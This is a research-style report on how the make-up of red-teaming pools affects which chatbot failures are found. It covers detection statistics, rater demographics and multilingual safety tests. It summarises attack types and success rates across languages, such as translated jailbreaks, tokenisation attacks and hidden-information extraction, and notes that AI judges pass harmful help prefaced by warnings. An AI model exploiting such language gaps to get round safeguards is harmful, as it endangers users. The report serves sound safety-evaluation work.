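If testers find 20 failures once and 10 twice, Chao's estimate of the number still unfound is 20² / (2 × 10), or 20. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies related methods to machine learning, describes this estimate as a lower bound. A system could have many extremely rare failures that barely affect either count.

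*STADS* (2018) reports a trial of the formula on ordinary software. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs, ran for a week on a popular image library to find as many different paths through the code as possible. After 12 hours, it had taken 447 paths once and 70 paths twice, and the formula gave an estimate of 78% for the share of reachable paths it had found. After 24 hours the estimate was 98%. These percentages imply totals of roughly 6,400 and 5,200 reachable paths. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the first total was probably too high and the second was certainly too low. The estimates were still much more useful than the time since the last discovery, which could change enormously within a minute.

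*STADS* limits these estimates to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The equivalent limit for a pool of people is the failures that at least one of them could find. Suppose the thousand non-speakers had produced those 20 single finds and 10 double finds, while the chatbot had another 50 failures that only speakers could see. None of the 50 could add to either count, so the formula would still give 20, as it would if there were 5,000 such failures or none. That answer would be correct as a minimum, but an organiser who took it for the number of failures remaining would stop too early.

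Testers can also distort the counts by copying one another. Eriksson describes a survey of tropical fish in which several divers may have reported the same animal, creating false duplicates. Suppose five of the 20 testers who each found a failure nobody else did show their prompts to a neighbour, who then reports the same failure. There are now 15 failures found once and 15 found twice. The estimate of failures still unfound drops from 20 to 7.5, although nobody has discovered anything new.

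*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for calculating an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed. A developer can check this limit after every test and stop once it is low enough, and the repeated checking doesn't make the result unreliable. In trials on records of people using coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, the limit fell below 10% after an average of 3,045 sessions.

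The guarantee depends on conditions that a narrow pool of testers may not meet. The developer must know how the test tasks differ from real use, and every task that users might set must have some chance of appearing in the test. A pool that never writes in Singlish fails the second condition. Every true failure must also have some chance of being labeled accurately, which is impossible if nobody who checks the answers knows what "ceca" means. With better statistics, a developer can tell when a pool is running out of new failures to find, but someone must still work out which failures that pool could never find.

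### Evidence from usability testing

Usability researchers have used the detection formula for decades. They watch people try out a website or program and note where they have trouble. In several early studies, a single user had an average 31% chance of revealing a given problem. At that rate, five users would reveal about 84% of the problems, which helped make five a popular number of users for a test.

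Nielsen (2000), who popularised the five-user rule, warned that it applied only to comparable users and that a site with very different groups of users needed more test users. *Why and when five test users aren’t enough* argues that the formula rests on unjustified assumptions about how people differ and can fail badly on realistic websites.

The experts who watch the users also notice different problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same videotapes of four test sessions. Of the 93 problems the evaluators listed between them, only 20% appeared on all four lists, while 46% appeared on just one.

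The pattern suggests that some problems were obvious and that most people overlook many of the others. If all 93 had been equally easy to see and the evaluators equally good, then with 46% of the problems on only one list, about 2% would have been on all four. The actual figure was 20%. If some problems are this much easier to see, an extra evaluator mostly finds the obvious ones again.

The evaluators all watched the same tapes of users, so they could differ only in what they recognised as a problem and chose to report. Red-teamers usually also choose their own prompts, so they have more ways to differ.

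Experience does not remove the effect. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003) and found that the average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared among both novices and experts, and for both trivial and severe problems. *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) describes an experiment in which 19 experienced professionals analysed recorded sessions. On average, each reported about a third of the problems that their group found. For problems that at least one person considered serious, the average rose to 50% in one group and 40% in the other.

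Some of this disagreement may not come from missed problems. A complaint that only one evaluator makes could be a subtle problem or a false alarm, and Hertzum and Jacobsen blame part of the effect on vague criteria that let almost anything count as a problem. Researchers also have to decide when two differently worded complaints describe the same problem. Even so, the professionals in the 2014 experiment often disagreed about the severity of problems that several of them had reported. Between 24% and 30% of these were critical to one person and minor to another.

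### Evidence from bug bounties

Bug bounties provide evidence about newcomers. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. A programme with twice as many hackers typically had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs.

That result exceeds what the detection formula predicts. As more people search for a fixed set of faults, they increasingly find the same ones, so doubling a pool of similar people should yield less than twice as many discoveries. Programmes with more bugs or better rewards probably attracted more hackers, so the comparison doesn't prove that adding hackers to a given programme would produce the same gain.

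Within a single bug bounty programme, a hacker's tenth rewarded bug was about one-seventieth as common as a first, but across all the programmes it was about one-eleventh as common. Hackers who had stopped finding bugs in one company's software could often still find them elsewhere.

Maillart and his co-authors think that each hacker has a particular set of skills and habits, finds the bugs that suit them, and then finds few others. They advise companies to put more effort into recruiting newcomers than into keeping hackers who have already done well. They also criticise Uber for using its bug bounty to choose hackers to hire. In their view, this treated hackers as interchangeable, when the evidence suggested that they complemented each other.

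Another possible explanation for the decline is that some hackers left before they ran out of ideas. New programmes offer easier bugs, and Maillart and his colleagues found that each launch reduced the number of reports that existing programmes received. The data did not include how long anyone spent searching, so it is unclear whether hackers got bored, left for better pay or reached the limit of what they could find. An organiser might bring back a hacker who left for easier money by raising the reward, but that would do little for one who had run out of ideas.

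### When would a few very able testers do better?

Some people think variety among testers is overrated. Dice's *Bug Bounties*, an article on a technology careers site, repeats an argument from an MIT book that most bounty hunters lack the skill to find serious flaws and that a small elite does nearly all the useful work. The evidence is second-hand, but the large differences in skill among Anthropic's crowdworkers and HackerOne's players make the argument plausible.

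A well-known theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page gives conditions under which a varied group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individuals. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) disputes that result and proves a rival theorem in which a much less varied group beats a fully varied group that is slightly less able. Because the answer depends on the assumptions, neither theorem can settle whom to recruit for a particular test.

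The detection formula is more helpful here because it separates the kinds of failure. Suppose everyone knows that a topic is worth testing and would recognise a bad answer, but getting one requires an unusually difficult jailbreak. Five specialists with a 30% chance each would find the failure 83% of the time, while five hundred ordinary testers with a 0.1% chance each would find it only 39% of the time. In that case, an organiser should hire the specialists. But if the failure involves a slur that none of the specialists knows, ten local speakers will do far better.

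Most tests have to look for both sorts of failure. Suppose again that a chatbot has equal numbers of English and Singlish faults, and that the organiser already has one specialist and can afford a second tester:

| Who is testing | English faults missed | Singlish faults missed | All faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| One local tester | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Two specialists | 1% | 49% | 25% |
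| One specialist and one local tester | 8% | 21% | 14.5% |

The local tester is worse overall but is still the better person to add, provided the gap is not too large. If the local tester missed 95% of the English faults and 60% of the Singlish ones, the mixed pair would miss about 26%, and a second specialist would be a slightly better choice. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues give the same warning about software teams, where a very different method can be so much less reliable that repeating the best one works better. The value of a second tester depends mostly on how well they find the faults that the first one tends to miss.

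These calculations give averages, and a particular team can do better or worse by chance. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in groups of three and let the majority decide, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some single programs were more reliable than some groups.

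## Does a tester's identity change what they find?

An organiser who wants two testers with different weaknesses can't see those weaknesses before the test starts. Sex, age and ethnicity are much easier to ask about, which is one reason people recommend a demographically mixed pool. They assume that testers from different groups try different subjects, elicit different faults, or recognise different answers as harmful. Any one of these could be true without the others.

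### The STAR experiment

The most direct test is Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), in which 225 people attacked a proprietary language model in January 2024. All lived in the United States and wrote in English. They produced 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each, and earned at least a local living wage for their time, so they had no financial reason to rush.

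Anthropic's crowdworkers had mostly chosen their own subjects. In STAR, software assembled each tester's instructions from randomly chosen parts. The instructions specified a rule to get the model to break, how aggressive to be, and an ordinary use to imitate, such as looking up information. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target, which could be a race, a gender or a combination such as Black women. Testers still picked the topic and wrote every message themselves.

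For those two rules, the researchers planned for half of the attacks on each group to come from its own members and half from other people. They found fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than they wanted, so those groups received fewer attacks. But because members and outsiders worked on the same model with the same kind of instructions, STAR's comparison is much fairer than one between two separate events.

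Two raters then judged on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their reasons. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Most testers also worked as raters, though never on a conversation they had already seen. The raters of an attack on a group normally belonged to that group, but Weidinger and colleagues also collected some ratings from outsiders to compare with those of group members.

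| What STAR measured | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Hate-speech conversations that raters judged to break the rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotype conversations that raters judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if membership made no difference. Only the gap in judging hate speech has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

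The paper also gives a combined figure for the two rules, but it is unreliable, so the separate figures are better to use. Out-group raters judged the rule broken in 30% of cases according to the text and 39% according to the table. Their separate rates for the two rules are both 41%, so the combined rate should be 41% too.

### Were members of a group better at attacking?

Outsiders were slightly more successful than members of the targeted group at breaking the assigned rule, but members were somewhat more successful at breaking any rule. These results give little support to Weidinger and colleagues' expectation that members would write more realistic attacks because they know the insults and stereotypes others use against them.

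A six-point gap on the second measure would matter if it were real, and a larger study might confirm it. But the raters judged only the assigned rule, while the testers themselves noted whether the model had broken any others. If the second measure relies on those notes, the gap may partly reflect members noticing more violations rather than causing more.

One likely reason for the weak result is that most Americans already know the common American stereotypes about women or Black people. Outsiders in STAR therefore knew much of what members knew. Outsiders might not share members' knowledge of "ceca".

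Knowing a stereotype doesn't teach testers how to get a chatbot to produce it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Korean testers attacked a stereotype about themselves. They struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success, which suggests that they had to learn how to attack a model.

STAR can't show whether members of a group would have thought of different things to try, because the instructions specified which rule to break and whom to target. A study that randomises targets is good for measuring how well people elicit faults, but it removes most of their choice about what to try.

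### What do people try when they choose for themselves?

Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with those from Anthropic's 2022 study and the 2023 DEF CON contest. They added a fourth set, in which users of a proprietary model had flagged something undesirable during real use in 2023. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source, used software to sort them into 20 clusters by similarity, and named the clusters by hand. Six of the clusters show how much the sources differed:

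| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Gender and race bias, women | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Account passwords and security, stories | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 359 | 1 | 70 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| Image analysis and software | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
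| All 20 clusters | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

Much of the difference in which faults testers look for comes from their instructions rather than from who they are. DEF CON participants tried mathematics because the organisers set a mathematics task, and STAR's testers wrote about race and gender because their instructions told them to. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the same AI attacker and method, changed only the instructions, and got different success rates.

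The models differed too, and a weakness that was easy to find in 2022 may have disappeared by 2024. The models also reply in different styles, which may have affected how the software grouped the conversations. STAR's testers couldn't upload files, so they couldn't test image analysis. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets and did not vary one condition at a time.

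The tester pools shared a gap in what they covered. Advice, image analysis and software made up 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 1% of the 11,626 test conversations. Anthropic's crowdworkers, the DEF CON crowd and STAR's testers were very different groups, so who they were is unlikely to explain the gap. All three groups were trying to make a model misbehave, whereas the users mostly wanted help with something, so a more varied set of attackers might leave the same gap.

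Some of that gap may be harmless. Users can flag dull restaurant recommendations or unnecessary refusals, which safety tests aren't designed to find. The counts don't separate these complaints from reports of dangerous medical or financial advice.

Researchers have gathered better evidence about how people choose what to try by watching them search. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to look for harmful bias in Google Images while thinking aloud. The participants then spent two weeks recording in a diary any problems they found in the systems they used. Their 160 reports covered subjects including religion, disability and body type as well as race and gender.

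The testers' ideas about where to look depended heavily on their own experience of bias and on bias they had seen elsewhere. This could affect what they find. For example, users had earlier noticed that an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned mostly photographs of Black women, and someone whose hair has never caused trouble at work has less reason to try that search.

Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a similar exercise in which members of the public examined Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is. The participants found the problems that experts had already reported and some that nobody had flagged before. Michelle Lam, who helped build the tool they used for the examination, said they had explored topics relevant to their own experience.

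Both studies make it plausible that identity affects what people try, but neither measures the size of the effect, because neither compared people from different groups who had the same task and the same amount of time. The people who came forward to search Google Images were also unusual. DeVos and colleagues invited every man who filled in their questionnaire but still had half as many men as women, and nobody who expressed interest described themselves as "very conservative". An experiment like STAR, but with testers free to choose their targets, would be more informative.

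### Do people recognise different harms?

STAR's clearest result is that in-group raters were more likely than outsiders to say that the model had definitely broken a rule, and less likely to say that it definitely hadn't. The raters' written explanations suggest why. In-group raters more often objected when an answer alluded to their group without naming it or contained a supposedly flattering stereotype, while outsiders more often objected when a user said something hateful and the model failed to challenge it. Outsiders also seemed more willing to pass an answer that came with a disclaimer.

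Some of the gap may come from differences between the conversations each group rated. In-group raters alone judged 59% of them, outsiders alone judged 24%, and only 17% had ratings from both. Individual raters also judged many conversations, so a few unusually strict ones could have influenced the result more than a simple significance test allows for. Still, this evidence suggests that a developer who can recruit only a few members of a group would gain more by asking them to judge answers than to write attacks.

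How much a nine-point difference matters depends on how an organiser combines the ratings. Suppose that each out-group rater has a 41% chance of flagging a given conversation, each in-group rater has a 50% chance, and five people rate it independently. If one objection is enough, the out-group panel flags it 93% of the time and the in-group panel 97%. If a majority of three must object, the figures drop to 33% and 50%, a gap of about 17 points, which is nearly twice the gap between individual raters.

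Majority voting may also explain a surprising result from an earlier Google study. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to rate the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings of every conversation, compared with three to five per item in most rating tasks.

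The crowd's majority verdict differed from that of an in-house safety expert, whose ratings other experts had checked, on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in only 4% the crowd said unsafe and the expert said safe. So the diverse crowd, judged by its majority verdict, was more lenient than the expert. But under majority voting, a conversation that 40 of the 104 people considered unsafe would count as safe, even if those 40 included most members of the group it insulted.

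In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) showed 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts to 637 people, spread evenly across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Raters whom an earlier project had trained in safety policy often passed images that this larger group considered biased. The two groups agreed more on violent and sexual images. The researchers had chosen images that divided the trained raters, which probably made the disagreement look larger than it would in an ordinary sample. They also didn't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so the difference could have come from the raters' training rather than their identities.

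The differences between demographic groups were small. The probability that a woman would give an image a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The first two probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters were asked how harmful *other people* would find the image. An organiser could therefore reduce some differences by changing the question.

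These small differences still changed some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and counted the images that a panel from one ethnic group would probably flag and a panel of everyone else would probably pass. For Black, Latinx and South Asian raters, the count was 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category, or about 6%.

Outsiders can also see harm where members of the group see none. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked Americans to rate 6,822 artificial social-media posts about eight groups. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post, and members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Overall, outsiders called posts toxic more often than members did, which is the reverse of STAR's result for hate speech.

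Compared with group members, outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic, and posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic. The task may have led outsiders to overestimate toxicity because they had to guess what would be toxic to somebody else, whereas participants in STAR judged whether a chatbot had broken a written rule. With only three people on each side, chance must also account for some of the disagreement.

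So a pool of testers that flags more answers hasn't necessarily found more faults. There is no independent measure of offensiveness, and both studies use the in-group's judgment as the standard. By that standard, outsiders in STAR missed some hate speech, while outsiders in *ModelCitizens* often flagged harmless content.

### Is identity a good guide to what somebody knows?

Testers who belong to a group may not know the slurs used against it. Someone in Mumbai may never have heard "ceca", a slur for Indians, while a Chinese Singaporean who reads local forums may know it well. An organiser who recruited only Indians to test for the slur could pick someone who wouldn't recognise it.

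Research on raters supports this objection. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) takes its title from the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members. It reports that adding raters' demographics to a model did not significantly improve its predictions of how individuals would judge toxic comments. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that many kinds of experience outside the usual demographic categories may help explain why people disagree.

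Two more studies linked people's experiences to their judgments of harm. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system. People who had met more toxic behaviour online, or who used social media more, tended to give higher ratings. Race did not predict ratings by itself. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) found that people from marginalised gender or sexual-orientation groups rated examples of bias as more harmful, but they found no similar pattern for people from marginalised races. Experience of discrimination also affected the ratings, as did having friends or relatives in a marginalised group, which suggests that people outside a group can learn from people in it.

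Identity usually explains a small share of disagreement. In *PluriHarms*, demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained about 27%. This comparison somewhat understates the relative importance of traits, because the researchers chose requests that ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, and almost anyone would rate the two extremes differently.

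Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, avoided that problem by separating differences between raters from differences between items. In six of the eight safety datasets they analysed, age, gender and, where available, ethnicity significantly improved the predictions. On average, these traits accounted for about 5% of the variation in how strict individual raters were, so they are a poor guide to how strict any one person will be.

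But it matters more to an organiser whether groups notice different problems than whether one group is stricter overall. Suppose women and men flag the same number of answers, but women notice more insults to women and men notice more insults to men. Gender would explain none of the difference in strictness between testers, yet a man and a woman together would find more insults than two men or two women. The covariance in the earlier calculations measures this effect.

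Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for effects of this kind in four datasets of harmful language. Once they allowed for differences between individual raters and items, almost no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. Some traits had effects that depended on the text. In one dataset, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters', and in another, women seemed to react more strongly to slurs related to prostitution.

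These effects weren't very stable. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters in one dataset into halves with similar backgrounds, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their method also discards weak effects aggressively, so it may have missed some real ones. The results support asking women to check for insults to women, but they don't reliably show which group will notice what.

Identity can have a weak effect on average and still change the verdict on a substantial number of items, because most items may produce no disagreement while some depend entirely on who is present. Saakyan and colleagues estimated that, in most of the datasets they checked, roughly 10% of items would pass as safe if one of four broad cultural groups were absent, or about 3% under a stricter test. Those groups reflect countries and their values, not age or gender, but the same reasoning applies to any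 trait.

The best practical defence of recruiting by identity is that organisers often don't know which experiences to ask about. Aroyo and colleagues describe demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. If an organiser already suspects that a chatbot will pick up slurs from Singaporean forums, asking applicants whether they read those forums is better than asking about their ethnicity. But an organiser who has never heard of the forums can't ask about them, and recruiting people with varied backgrounds is a crude way to bring in knowledge the organiser doesn't know is missing.

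Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people whom hate speech targets have a stronger claim than outsiders to judge it, whether or not they find more faults. An organiser who accepts this argument can let members of the targeted group decide disputed cases and still choose who attacks the system based on skill.

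## What do testers miss outside their own language, country or profession?

A tester's ethnicity is a rough guide to what they know, but their languages and profession are more useful and easier to check. The number of faults that appear only in certain languages is harder to establish, and it has changed since 2023.

### Singapore's nine-country challenge

In November 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence gathered 54 people in Singapore to look for cultural bias in four language models. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes most of them as experts in language and culture, not AI.

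Before the event, the testers helped decide what to look for by collecting examples of bias in online workshops and voting on the kinds that mattered most in their countries. Indian participants added caste, South Koreans added physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants described a bias against young people. The organisers settled on four shared categories (gender, geography or national identity, race or religion, and social class) and a fifth for biases specific to one country.

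Each team worked through the same categories in English and then in a regional language, and tried to write like ordinary users. The instructions advised against asking for a story about a woman who fails at work because women are less capable. A better prompt came from a worker who doubted whether the company should keep a colleague who might soon become pregnant. Testers could use up to three prompts per attempt. A success earned three points if it took one prompt and one point if it took three, with bonuses for variety.

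Testers flagged outputs they considered biased, and raters decided which to accept. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online that December.

| Round | Flagged by testers | Accepted by raters | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

IMDA took the higher regional figure as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warned that the testers' language skills also affected the figure. The difference may also come from the grading, since IMDA's associates judged the English round, while each country appointed a native speaker to judge its regional language. The native speakers may have recognised more harm, or been less strict about what they accepted. The percentages also leave out outputs that nobody flagged, so they don't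 show how often the models failed.

Some of the failures would have meant little to an outsider. One tester asked for a conversation among three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and the model named them Kok Wei, Siva and Razif respectively. A Singaporean would recognise these as Chinese, Indian and Malay names, each paired with an offence that fits a local stereotype of that group. In another case, Thai testers gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about an old chicken and a snakehead fish, and the model repeated it. The idiom usually describes someone clever or experienced.

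Local knowledge can also show that a criticized response is reasonable. One tester complained that a model had suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. IMDA thought the complaint might be unfair, because many Indians look for a partner from their own region.

The national teams were small; Japan sent six people, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). India's team tested Hindi but none of the country's other regional languages, and Singapore's tested Malay, so Singlish was not tested separately. A country's inclusion is weak evidence that anyone tested the way most of its people write.

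The second challenge, in January 2026, allows a fairer comparison because the same people attempted the same seven tasks in English and a regional language. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract hidden information from simulated apps. IMDA reports that attacks exploiting how a model breaks up text succeeded 22% of the time in English and 53% in regional languages. Appeals to authority or social custom succeeded more often in English (38%) than in regional languages (26%). Testers who had solved a task in one language may have found it easier in the other, which could have affected the success rates in either language.

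Vietnamese testers solved the easy tasks within half an hour, but had much less success when they tried their Vietnamese prompts on apps in other languages, such as Malay. Testing one regional language is therefore a poor substitute for testing another.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Translating a fixed set of prompts makes languages easier to compare, but it keeps testers from trying their own ideas. Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union took this approach in the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts and tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages.

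Human raters found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards against jailbreaks were weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, English did worse than several other languages, which a team looking for weaknesses only outside English would have missed.

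An AI model also judged the answers, and its verdicts differed from the human raters' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, they differed because the AI judge passed an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. A developer that saves money by using an AI judge for languages its staff can't read may therefore have its least reliable checking in those languages, where its staff are also least able to notice the errors.

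Translated prompts also carry over the concerns of whoever wrote the originals. For the network's later exercise on AI agents, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Kenya's team wrote ten new tasks about fraud, while the other 148 or so tasks came from existing datasets.

### How large is the gap between languages in 2026?

The best-known results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that the share of requests that got past the model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4 and puts the share below 15% for languages with plenty of text. Deng and colleagues (2024) found that harmful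 answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages.

Researchers from Scale AI, a data company, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute repeated Deng's test on 13 newer models. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, report unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The average hides large differences between models, however:

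| Model | Extra unsafe answers in low-resource languages (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Lee and colleagues report a gap of more than one point for Gemini 3 Pro, although they also state that no leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had a gap that large. The larger gaps in small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B still matter to users, because companies can build products on these models.

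Some models are less safe in English than in low-resource languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five developers and collected 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two configurations did worse in English, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it didn't understand the question, so Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's answers for signs of misunderstanding. They found such signs in only 2.2% of cases, too few to explain the pattern.

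*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an automated benchmark, found that models scored slightly lower on average in a mixture of English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese than in English alone. On a scale where 1 means refusing every harmful request, 12 models averaged 0.60 in English and 0.57 in the mixture. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell much further, from 0.65 to 0.53. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores because a separate filter blocked every prompt before it reached them, so their scores don't measure how the models themselves would behave in any language.

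A foreign language can also enter a conversation without the user typing it. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), models received requests in English and read web pages in other languages. When four closed models had to answer in the page's language instead of English, their harmfulness score rose from 50.3% to 57.4%. The increase was concentrated in Chinese and Hindi, which have more text available than the other languages tested, so testers who checked only languages with little text would have missed most of it.

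*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports a much more alarming result, though it needs careful reading. Native speakers translated 500 prompts into 12 South Asian languages, and an AI judge labelled ten models' answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. All 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. For example, answers about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes were labelled unsafe in Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

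Complete agreement across 12 languages is a demanding standard. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would get it only about 12% of the time. A refusal in one language and a safe answer in another also count as disagreement, though both are harmless. The judge's labels were sometimes wrong, and matched those of bilingual raters only moderately well. The study is good evidence of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that models are dangerous in most of these languages.

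### Why translated attacks can give false reassurance

Lee and colleagues' main experiment shows how a test can make models look safer in a language than they are. Specialists wrote attacks about weapons, terrorism, crime and military secrets, and refined them against American models. Korean speakers then translated the attacks, and made versions with Korean places or organisations when the originals mentioned American ones.

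The attacks scored on average about 10 points lower in Korean than in English on a 100-point scale of harmfulness. When the researchers replaced each elaborate attack with a short, direct request, the average gap almost disappeared. The five open models now complied more often in Korean, by 6 points, while the closed models remained safer in Korean, by 4.5 points.

This suggests that much of the open models' apparent safety came from attacks that translation had weakened. A Korean specialist writing from scratch might have found different weaknesses. The closed models' lower scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse more in Korean, since models also refused harmless requests more often in that language.

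Local knowledge can help testers find safeguards that are missing or work only in some places. Some answers changed with the local details of a request, and translation alone would not have revealed this. Claude Opus 4.5 refused a request involving al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, but treated an equivalent request about a Korean criminal network as fiction. It also answered a request about obtaining an illegal gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon.

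A long list of languages in a system card does not by itself show that the developer tested them well. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes an audit of Hausa, Swahili and French datasets in which claims of coverage often did not hold once the auditors examined a single language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends using more than translated benchmarks, partly because its analysis found only weak links between how models represent harmful requests in low-resource languages and in English.

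### When an answer only sounds dangerous

A fluent reader may still be unable to judge an answer about chemistry, medicine or law. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous if they would work and if they provide information that is hard to find elsewhere. A layperson may see frightening chemical names and flag a recipe that would produce nothing. In medicine, a layperson can easily make the opposite mistake and see nothing suspicious in a polite answer that recommends twice the safe dose of a drug.

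Automated scoring has the same difficulty. *AIR-BENCH Live* gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for a full answer, so sound advice and dangerous advice can receive the same score. In its category for advice in heavily regulated industries, half of the 12 models that reached the judge scored below 0.10. A specialist would have to read their answers to tell whether the advice was sound.

Legal judgments depend on the country as well as the profession. In the multilingual joint exercise, Canada's team assessed Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian copyright in Eliot's work had expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for illegal behaviour. A rater who didn't know this could have penalised a model for helping with something lawful.

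Specialists can pass some of their knowledge on to raters. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, they wrote an average of six yes-or-no questions per prompt to break a vague judgment about danger into smaller ones. Two human raters agreed on 94% of these questions in a sample, but both were experienced red-teamers, so this doesn't show that laypeople could do the same. AI judges struggled most with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

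Raters who agree may also be wrong. In the part of the test about military secrets, they could not check whether an answer was true, so they judged whether it appeared to reveal sensitive information. A model could therefore fail for inventing the location of a missile base.

### Do specialists find more than other people?

Singapore's first challenge allows a rough comparison of in-person and online testers. Raters accepted 60.4% of the outputs flagged by the 54 people who attended and 60.8% of those flagged online. The in-person testers each found several times as many accepted failures, although they had half a day and the online event lasted 12 days. Since the acceptance rates were nearly the same, the difference may reflect effort more than judgment.

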